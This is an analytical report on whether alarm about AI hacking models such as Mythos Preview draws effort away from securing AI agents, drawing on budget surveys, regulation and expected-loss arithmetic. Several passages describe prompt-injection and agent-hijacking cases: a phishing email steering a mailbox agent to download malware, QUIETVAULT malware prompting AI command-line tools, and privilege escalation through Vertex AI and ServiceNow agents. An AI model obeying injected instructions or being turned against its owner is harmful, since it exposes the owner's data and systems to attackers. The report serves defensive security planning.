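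*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes from the study that the distraction claim is untrue. That is a fair reading for public opinion, but it doesn't carry over to security teams, because an engineer who rates both risks nine out of ten still can't spend the same afternoon on both. The participants were also members of the public who read a handful of headlines once, none about hacking models or hijacked agents. A security chief may face months of board questions about Mythos Preview, and may move staff to answer them without ever deciding that agents matter less.

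The research review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how institutions set agendas, allocate money and direct regulators.

### Orders for models, advice for agents

US officials have acted more forcefully on powerful models than on agents. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models.

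According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide the models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government relented on 1 July. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

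Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that regulators now pay too much attention to the terms on which developers release models and too little to how people deploy them. Their main example is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in is good evidence that rules on public release miss some dangers, since one of the models involved was never meant for release. It is weaker evidence about ordinary companies' agents, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

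Agents have received guidance instead. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US agency for cyber and infrastructure security, announced joint advice from six agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on adopting agents. The document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), warns, for example, that an attacker could hide instructions in a phishing email and get an agent that monitors the mailbox to download malware.

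The agencies published this only 24 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so alarm about the model did not stop publication. But six agencies probably need months to agree on a document, and they may have done most of the work before April. A follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate on 24 July is better evidence of continuing effort. It covers agents that help with cyber defence, and warns about prompt injection, excessive privileges and failures that spread between connected systems. The directorate still encourages organisations to adopt AI for defence, whereas the AI Now Institute advises them not to use agents for that purpose.

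The claim that concern about hacking models draws attention from agent security is partly right about official action, since companies can ignore guidance but Anthropic had to comply with the Commerce Department. That difference may reflect how easy it was to act as much as what officials thought most important. Only a few companies make the strongest models, and a single order to one of them took effect almost at once. No official could secure agents with one order, because thousands of companies have connected them to different tools, with different permissions. There is also no sign that the Commerce Department's export-control staff would otherwise have worked on agent security.

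Glasswing's budget is also poor evidence that concern about hacking models takes effort from agent security. The $100 million that Anthropic offered is the largest single sum in the dispute, but it consists of credits for Anthropic's own product, valued at Anthropic's own prices. After the trial period, Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. No partner had to cut its agent-security budget to accept the credits.

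Agent security is more likely to lose staff time, because it takes people to clear the repair bottleneck that Anthropic described in June. Some Glasswing partners, such as Microsoft and Google, also build widely used agents. An engineer there who spends the summer fixing old software flaws may not have time to redesign an agent's permissions. This is the most plausible way for concern about hacking models to take effort from agent security, but it would show up in the companies' staffing records rather than in Glasswing's budget.

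### What security chiefs say they fund

Surveys of security chiefs should help show whether money has moved, but two accounts of one survey differ on whether budgets grew at all. The research firm IANS interviewed 500 US security executives for a September 2026 report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (2026), the median budget did not grow, and 55% of respondents kept theirs flat or cut it. According to *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026), spending rose 5%, compared with 4% a year earlier. Both can be true if 5% is an average, because a few large increases can raise the average without affecting the median.

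Evanta's *CISO Priorities and Investment Trends 2026* (2026), based on more than 1,300 security chiefs, gives a similar picture to IANS. The consultancy BCG, the IT services company Cognizant in *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026), and the investment firm a16z describe something close to a boom. For a16z's *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees.

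| Survey | Respondents | Share with rising budgets | Period |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Evanta | 1,300+ | 40% | 2026, compared with 2025 |
| IANS | 500 | 45% at most | 2026 |
| BCG | About 300 | Over 80% | Into 2027 |
| Zhang and Colby | 100 | 87% | Expected for 2027 |
| Cognizant | 201 | 97% | Year to October 2026 |

Some of the gap arises because the surveys cover different periods and kinds of company. But IANS and Cognizant both asked US security leaders about roughly the same year, and one found that most budgets had stalled while the other found that nearly all had grown. The three highest figures come from firms that sell advice or services, or invest in technology companies, so they benefit when customers think everyone else is spending more. Their figures may still be accurate, but the lower ones are a safer guide to the typical company.

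The term "AI" is also ambiguous in spending surveys. In the IANS survey, 69% of respondents named AI as a priority for new funding, which could mean buying AI tools for the security team, protecting the company's own AI, or defending against attackers who use AI. Evanta (2026) reports that "Enabling and Protecting AI" was the top priority among more than 1,600 security chiefs, but that option also combines several kinds of work. A large rise in "AI security" spending could therefore include very little for securing agents.

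A survey by ETR (2026), a technology research firm, is more useful because it covered protection for language models and generative AI specifically. Of 517 security leaders, 59% planned to spend more on this protection, which put it ahead of cloud security for the first time. ETR published the survey on 19 March, almost three weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Organisations in the same survey had put little of that intention into practice. A fifth had no security controls specific to agents, and only 3% had deployed such controls broadly. BCG likewise found that only 23% of organisations monitored or logged their agents and under 20% had tools to detect prompt injection. BCG's slides date its survey to March, before Mythos, although its article mentions a new model that had found thousands of serious flaws. The slides also show that only 70 of the 302 respondents answered the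 question on controls, so 23% is about 16 organisations.

*The CISO Report 2026* (2026) from Splunk, which sells security monitoring software, sounds much more encouraging. In it, 78% of 650 security chiefs reported having dedicated security teams for AI agents. This figure can be consistent with the others if companies named a team before giving it many resources, or if existing staff took on the job as an extra duty. Having a team for agents is weak evidence that a company has limited what its agents can do.

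### What would count as displacement

Displacement requires either a fixed supply of money or staff, some of which moved to hacking models, or an identifiable task that somebody dropped.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the similar, older argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. The effects attributed to this talk, even if real, may have other causes and may not reduce work on present harms. For instance, ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment in AI and the worry about extinction. Similarly, the rapid spread of agents could explain both why companies are spending more on AI security and why their leaders are more worried about AI in general.

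The March surveys are the best evidence against blaming Mythos Preview for the weak state of agent security. Nearly every organisation in ETR's sample lacked broad controls before the model became public. Alarm about Mythos could still have slowed improvement after April, but showing that would require a later survey with the same question. Even if the use of broad controls had risen slowly, there could be other explanations, such as companies adding agents faster than they can secure them. In security work alone, ETR found that the share of organisations using or testing agents had risen from 27% to 37% in a year.

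Security budgets seem tight enough that concern about hacking models could take effort from agent security. IANS found that software's share of security spending rose from 29% to 35% in a year. If a typical budget grew by 5%, spending on everything except software would have fallen by about 4%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages from different companies. It also doesn't show that agent security lost out, because the extra software may include tools to protect agents. But a company that spends more on tools and less on everything else may struggle to find engineers to rework its agents' permissions.

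Some of this shifting also began before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's announcement, describes a survey by RH-ISAC, a security group for retailers and hospitality companies. Many respondents said AI projects had no real effect on their total security budget, and others were paying for them by moving money from existing work. BCG also expects companies to cut back elsewhere to fund AI protection. If so, agent security may be gaining money at the expense of older work. That would add to Schmitter's worry about unpatched software, but it is nearly the opposite of the complaint that agents are neglected.

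These results include no example of a company postponing a task because of Mythos Preview. The clearest recent interruption came from actual flaws in PHP, which roughly 70% of websites use. Zhang and Colby describe companies rushing to patch it in October after researchers in an OpenAI programme helped uncover flaws more than a decade old. The rush surely delayed other work, probably including work on agents at some companies. But those teams were fixing a real weakness in software they used, so they weren't losing security time to hype. Whether patching was a better use of the week depends on the damage each job would have prevented.

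Glasswing's staggered start provides a more direct way to check whether searching for flaws takes effort from agent security. The first partners had access to Mythos Preview from early April, and the second group joined in June. If there is such an effect, the first group should have fixed its agents' known problems more slowly than the second during April and May. The comparison would be imperfect because the groups differ in size and expertise, but it would be much more informative than asking security chiefs which risk worries them most.

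### Whether the alarm raised budgets instead

Alarm about Mythos Preview could also have helped agent security by persuading boards to increase security spending overall. In Zhang and Colby's survey, the main reasons for higher spending were threats from AI-equipped attackers and the risks of the company's own AI deployments. A security chief who gets money because the board fears AI hackers can spend some of it on securing agents, particularly on access controls that also help against those hackers.

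The spending figures only modestly support this. Growth in the IANS survey rose only slightly, from 4% the year before to 5%. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) also found average growth of 5%, and 58% of its respondents considered their budgets too small for AI-related risks. BCG's respondents were already raising budgets in March, so Mythos Preview can't have caused those increases.

Timing may hide some of the displacement. Companies usually set budgets once a year, so many had fixed their 2026 spending before April. Any extra money would mostly arrive in 2027, the year Zhang and Colby asked about. Right after the announcement, security teams had to take on new work with roughly their existing money and staff. Displacement was therefore most likely in mid-2026, and it may fade in 2027 if budgets rise as expected.

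Companies can also change which department pays for agent security. Forrester's *2026 Really Is This Risky* (2026) advises them to treat AI security as a cost of doing business rather than a charge on the security department. If the sales team wanted an agent that reads customers' emails, the sales budget would then pay for securing it. Agent security and patching would compete less for money, and the sales team would see the agent's full cost. This would not help with a shortage of skilled engineers, whom both jobs need.

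Cognizant's survey suggests that companies still worry about the security of the AI tools they deploy. In the past year, 82% of respondents had paused an AI deployment over security concerns. Cognizant sells help with this problem, and a pause could mean anything from a day's delay to a cancelled project. Still, companies worried only about outside hackers would have had little reason to pause their own deployments.

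### Whether prompt injection is itself a distraction

Jason Rebholz thinks the distraction comes from within agent security. In *You Don't Need Prompt Injection to Compromise Agentic Systems*, Rebholz calls prompt injection one of the greatest risks to agents but also "the greatest distraction in securing these systems". Rebholz argues that companies keep trying to stop models from being fooled, when they should assume the model will fail and protect the data and tools around it.

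Rebholz gives examples from two security firms. XM Cyber found that default settings in Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI systems, could let a user with few privileges gain the broader privileges of the service's own agents. AppOmni found that an outsider could impersonate any user of the business software ServiceNow and run its AI workflows, for instance to create new accounts. Neither attack required slipping hidden instructions to a model. Both were researchers' demonstrations. Rebholz writes for Evoke Security, which sells protection for agents.

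The advice is still sound. In both the Instagram takeovers and the Cline attack, limits outside the model would have been a more reliable fix than a model more resistant to injections.

Companies probably aren't fixated on prompt injection, though. Fewer than a fifth of BCG's respondents had tools to detect it. Security leaders in Cognizant's survey ranked it among their lowest concerns, even though it had one of the highest incident rates. They worried more about phishing and about employees using AI tools without permission. The incident rates are hard to interpret, because "incident" may cover attempts that did no harm, and companies that monitor more will find more. But even if these leaders pay too little attention to prompt injection, concern about hacking models may not be the only reason, because the threats they rank above it include familiar ones that worried them long before Mythos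 Preview.

The fixation Rebholz describes seems more common among researchers and vendors, who can measure an attack success rate and sell a filter that lowers it. Limiting an agent's permissions is harder to turn into a product, because someone has to work out what each agent needs and remove the rest. ETR's respondents already worried about agents with excessive privileges. Yet according to Erik Bradley, ETR's chief strategist, the control best able to stop unauthorised actions was the least widely adopted.

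## How to weigh frequent small losses against rare large ones

Companies setting their 2027 security budgets have to compare common, modest losses with rare, enormous ones. The standard measure is expected loss, which is how often an event happens multiplied by how much it costs each time. Ten hijackings a year at $100,000 each give an expected loss of $1 million a year. A $100 million break-in with a 1% chance of happening each year has the same expected loss, although in most years it costs nothing.

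Expected loss is an average, so a rare large loss can pull it far above the typical loss. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents, the median ransom among victims who paid was $139,875. If 99 victims each lost that much and one lost $100 million, the median would stay the same but the average would be about $1.1 million. A company that prepared only for the typical attack would, in this example, ignore almost 90% of the expected loss.

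### What the next dollar buys

A budget should go where the next dollar prevents the most loss. That is not necessarily the larger risk, which can be very expensive to reduce. Cline could have removed its bot's command-line access for almost nothing, whereas a company can spend millions on its old servers and end up only slightly safer.

Patching shows how returns on security spending can fall. Verizon found that 60–70% of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit were still unpatched a week after detection, regardless of the year, the number of flaws or how well developed the organisation's processes were. Three years of new tools and official pressure had barely changed that rate. Spending more on the same methods may therefore achieve little, even though unpatched flaws are the most common way attackers get in.

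Money spent on choosing which flaws to fix first could do more. In Verizon's model, the chance that attackers return to a flaw roughly halves 30 days after its last known use, then halves again at 90 days and at around nine months. A team with too many flaws to fix can use this to decide which can wait, though Verizon warns that AI could disrupt this pattern by making exploits cheaper to develop.

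Access control may have more room for improvement. Verizon looked at weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud systems of companies' suppliers and found that fixing half of them took almost eight months. This is partly because it is hard to decide which permissions are excessive, so spending on access control would not produce quick results everywhere either.

### How intruders get in, and how often AI is involved

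Verizon's figures cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the 2025 investigations of Google's incident-response business. Both put software flaws first:

| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% |
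| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Live deception (voice phishing only for Mandiant) | 6% | 11% |

The lower rows are hard to compare because the two companies define the categories differently and see different victims. The table also records only the first step of each breach, so it understates the importance of passwords. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches.

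Neither company's main findings include the share of breaches in which attackers used AI, or the share in which someone hijacked the victim's AI. The 31% in the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. The headline wrongly gives it as the share with AI-assisted attacks.

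The available evidence suggests that AI mostly helped attackers do familiar work faster in 2025. Mandiant saw attackers use it for research, deception and writing malware, but did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". Verizon examined Anthropic's records of 793 people or groups it had caught misusing Claude. The median one sought help with about 15 attack techniques, but under 2.5% of the cases involved a rare technique, defined as one found in at most one known hacking tool. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted methods of breaking in, but its share of actual breaches had barely changed in years.

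These records cover only people who used Claude and got caught. Attackers who use common techniques may still be dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis of such cases, questions the usual assumption that an attacker's sophistication or range of techniques shows how much risk they pose.

There is even less data on AI as the target. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that many put source code and other company data into unapproved services. Staff caused those leaks without any attacker hijacking anything. Mandiant describes malware called QUIETVAULT that searches an infected computer for AI command-line tools and prompts any it finds to look for configuration files. This is a real case of attackers turning a victim's AI tool against its owner, but one case can't show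 how often this happens.

All these figures also predate Mythos Preview and ARTEX. They are still a good guide to how attackers get in, but they don't reliably predict how much AI will help attackers in 2027.

A company can't work out its own risk from these figures either. In an appendix to Verizon's study, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns that a company does not have a 48% chance of a ransomware attack just because ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches. That figure covers only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and ended up in the data. To get a yearly probability, a company also needs to know how many similar firms had no breach. If 5% of similar firms suffered a breach each year, and 31% of those breaches began with a software flaw, the chance of a breach that began that way would be about 1.6% a year.

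### A model of what AI adds

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate how much AI adds to the expected loss from nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiply four factors:

*expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

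Small increases in these factors compound. If AI raised each by 50%, the expected loss would be about five times as high. The chance of success is also a product, of the chances that each step works, under the model's assumption that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. A ten-step attack succeeds about 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and about 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time.

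The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help, using published incident data and a review by specialists. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and discussed their answers before giving final estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, answered for all nine scenarios. Finally, the team drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

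With the best AI of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest proportional rise. The main factor behind the increases varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

These estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable model, which should not happen when the better model can do everything the weaker one can.

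The finding that AI reduced the expected loss in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, is also doubtful. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's and left out some of its rare, very large losses, which lowers the average even if the real danger hasn't changed.

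Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may discover that one expects many more attackers while the other expects more damage from each, and those beliefs require different defences. But the model cannot show which risk should take priority, because it covers only attackers who use AI and has no scenario for hijacked agents. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the model doesn't measure the effect of safeguards such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview.

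### A worked example with invented numbers

No published figures allow a direct comparison of the two risks, but an invented example can show which facts would decide it. Suppose a firm loses $1 million a year to people who hijack its AI agents. It also faces a possible $100 million loss from an AI-driven break-in, with probability *p* each year. The firm can afford one of three measures, which all cost the same:

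- **Securing its agents** cuts the hijacking loss by 60%, which saves $0.6 million a year.
- **Defending against intrusion** cuts the expected loss from the break-in by 20%, which saves $20 million × *p*.
- **A shared control**, such as tighter limits on what every account and program can reach, cuts the hijacking loss by 40% and the expected break-in loss by 15%. It saves $0.4 million + $15 million × *p*.

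Without the shared control, the two measures are worth the same when *p* is 3%, because 3% of $20 million is $0.6 million. The break-in's expected loss is then $3 million a year, three times the hijacking loss. If *p* were 2%, the break-in would still be the larger risk, but securing the agents would be the better purchase.

The shared control is best over a wide range. It beats securing the agents once *p* is above about 1.3%, and beats intrusion defence until *p* reaches 8%:

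| Yearly chance of the break-in | Securing agents saves | Intrusion defence saves | Shared control saves |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | $0.60 million | $0.20 million | $0.55 million |
| 3% | $0.60 million | $0.60 million | $0.85 million |
| 5% | $0.60 million | $1.00 million | $1.15 million |
| 10% | $0.60 million | $2.00 million | $1.90 million |

The best choice also changes after the first purchase. Once the firm has secured its agents, $0.4 million of the loss remains. If a second round of the same work again removed 60% of the remaining loss, it would save $0.24 million, and intrusion defence would be the better next step once *p* is above 1.2%. A firm that has done nothing about its agents should therefore often start by securing them, even if it should later spend much more on intrusion defence.

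A government has to count more than one firm's losses. Suppose it protects 1,000 such firms, and one attack would hit them all. Their direct losses would be $100 billion, but the failure of so many suppliers, banks and hospitals at once would also harm others, bringing the total to $500 billion. Securing every firm's agents still saves $0.6 billion a year. Intrusion defence now saves $100 billion × *p*, so the break-even point falls to 0.6%.

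The break-even point falls because of the knock-on damage. If the 1,000 firms lost only $100 billion in total, it would stay at 3%, whether the attack hit them all at once or one at a time.

The example simplifies by treating every hijacking loss as small and every AI-driven break-in as rare. The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from Binance used one of its AI tools, although nobody knows how much the tool contributed, and many ARTEX intrusions led to little or no theft. A firm whose agent can move large sums should add a rare, large hijacking loss to its own calculation.

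### Whether shared controls exist

No measurements exist for the 40% and 15% in the example, so the case for shared controls depends on whether the same control helps against both risks. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) lists separate defences for three dangers: attackers who use AI, attackers who target a company's agents, and agents that cause harm without an attacker. Taken literally, the three lists share no defences. The first includes fast patching and logins that resist phishing, the second includes limited privileges and careful storage of secrets, and the third includes human approval and a way to undo an agent's actions.

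Many of the items are the same measure under different names, though. Limited privileges and good records help against both hijackers and intruders, and tested backups let a company recover from either. Fast patching mainly helps against intruders, and filters for injected instructions mainly help against hijackers.

Small and large losses can also belong to the same attack. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), an earlier break-in by another group was the most common starting point for ransomware, at 30% of cases. One group gets in by a minor method, such as a fake browser update, then passes the access to another group, which does the serious damage. The median time between the break-in and the handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A control that stops the minor break-in may therefore prevent a large loss that the company would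 have counted separately.

If a hijacked agent can give an intruder the same kind of foothold, the example leaves out some of the savings from securing agents. If one in ten large break-ins began with a hijacked agent, and securing the agents stopped 60% of those, it would save a further $6 million × *p*. The firm's break-even point would then rise from 3% to about 4.3%. No published data show the true proportion of large break-ins that begin this way.

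### What the sums leave out

**Correlated failure** means that many defences fail together for the same reason. It makes the worst year much worse, because repair teams and insurers cannot help everyone at once. Verizon found that suppliers were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. That figure includes both flaws in purchased software and break-ins at suppliers, and a single weakness of either kind can expose many customers. Agents that run on the same model can also fail together, so a government shouldn't assume that hijacking losses will always be small and separate.

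**Lead time** matters because a defence has to be ready before the attack. A firm that needs two years to replace its old systems should use its estimate of *p* for two years from now. If *p* is 1% today but will be 5% by then, a firm using today's figure would wrongly put the work off. Quick fixes should still usually come first. Removing an agent's unnecessary permissions might take a day, and delaying a two-year project by a day adds almost no risk.

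One $100 million loss can be worse than a hundred losses of $1 million because it may be irreversible. A firm can learn from small losses and recover between them, but a large one may force it to close. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms thought a serious security problem would probably put them out of business. This was the firms' own expectation, and the real failure rate may be lower. A firm that one loss could ruin may sensibly pay more than the expected loss to prevent it.

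But bankruptcy can also make owners care too little about large losses. If the firm in the example is worth $50 million, its owners can lose no more than that, and creditors and customers bear the rest. For the owners, a defence that makes the break-in 20% less likely saves only $10 million × *p*, so the value of *p* at which they break even doubles to 6%.

**Attackers adapt**, so neither the $1 million nor *p* stays fixed. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while voice phishing rose to second place. Better email defences may have pushed criminals towards the telephone, but the shares can't prove this, because a rise in one method lowers the share of the others. If attackers switch, closing one route saves less than calculated, which strengthens the case for controls that limit damage whatever the route.

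Cheap AI also changes which victims are worth attacking, as ARTEX has shown. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that companies have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, and that attackers with AI agents can profit from thousands of targets even if nearly every attempt fails.

The threshold depends heavily on the price of an attempt, as AISI's comparison shows. If a successful break-in earns the attacker $10,000, attempts that cost $85 each break even at a success rate of 0.85%. At $1.19 an attempt, the break-even rate is about 0.012%. A small firm that has never interested a skilled attacker therefore can't assume that its *p* will stay low.

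Every line of the calculation relies on uncertain estimates, but a firm only needs to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even point. If everyone's guesses lie between 5% and 15%, they are all above it, and further argument won't change the decision. If the guesses fall on both sides, the firm should use their average. For example, a firm that thinks 1% and 9% equally likely should calculate with 5%, because the saving rises in proportion to *p*. The effect of a defence may be just as uncertain. If intrusion defence cuts the expected loss by only 10%, the break-even point is 6%.

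Martin-Vegue considers a company's own history the strongest evidence for adjusting the published averages. This works well for frequent events. In his example, a hospital that had fallen for phishing twice in 18 months improved its training, and the share of staff who clicked on test messages dropped from 28% to 8%. But a company's history is a poor guide to rare events. A firm with a 3% yearly chance of disaster has a 74% chance of getting through ten years without one, so it can learn very little from a clean record.

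Budgets can be biased towards preventing frequent small losses because progress is easier to measure. A manager can show that hijackings have fallen by 60% but can't show that a disaster has become 20% less likely. Budgets can also be biased towards preventing rare disasters, because almost any expense can seem justified if someone assumes enough damage. Writing down the probability, the damage and the expected effect of the defence separately makes both mistakes easier to catch.

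### A loss no single firm can prevent

A disclosure in December 2026 involved a risk that a company can hardly budget for. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their research had found cryptographic weaknesses. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, among other things. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this work and leave anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency.

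In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, so the disclosure does not show that a disaster is near.

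Some large losses need a collective defence. If a widely used encryption method failed, a bank could not switch to another on its own, because its customers' browsers, its suppliers and other banks would have to support the new method too. Many organisations would be exposed at the same time, since everyone relies on a small number of standards. Replacing the method would take a long time, and some of the damage would be permanent, because anyone who had stored old encrypted messages might later be able to read them. A single firm can do little beyond keeping a list of where it uses encryption, so that it can switch quickly when a replacement is ready.

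Publishing a weakness too early could help attackers, but if the companies keep it secret, the people who maintain the standards can't replace what they don't know is broken. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause in research would delay the defenders who observe it but might not delay anyone else.

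### Why firms, developers and governments should choose differently

A **firm** should usually start with its own agents, because only it can decide what they may access and the first fixes are often cheap. If it doesn't know its *p*, the safest next purchase is controls that help against both risks. But a firm with no agents has no hijacking loss to reduce. And a break-in at a company that makes a browser or backs up other firms' data can spread to all its customers, so that company should weigh the risks more like a government.

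A **model developer** affects both risks for everyone who uses its models. If a new model cut hijacking losses by 5% at 1,000 firms like the one in the example, it would save them $50 million a year. Restricting dangerous hacking requests can also lower *p* for people who don't use the developer's models, though cheap open-weight models limit the effect. Most of these savings go to others, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on reducing either risk. Only the developer can secure its own test environments, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

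A **government** should act on large break-ins at a lower probability than a firm would, because it has to count the knock-on damage. In the example, when *p* is 1%, each firm saves slightly more by securing its agents ($0.60 million a year) than by choosing the shared control ($0.55 million). If all 1,000 firms secure their agents, they save $0.6 billion a year. If they all chose the shared control, the country would save $1.15 billion, because that control also prevents some of the knock-on damage. A subsidy of just over $50,000 per firm, or about $50 million in total, would be enough to make them choose the shared control.

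Governments can also pay for work that no firm has enough reason to fund, such as repairing open-source software or replacing weak encryption. Securing agents should still be among their priorities, because officials use agents too and one successful prompt injection could affect many firms that use the same model.
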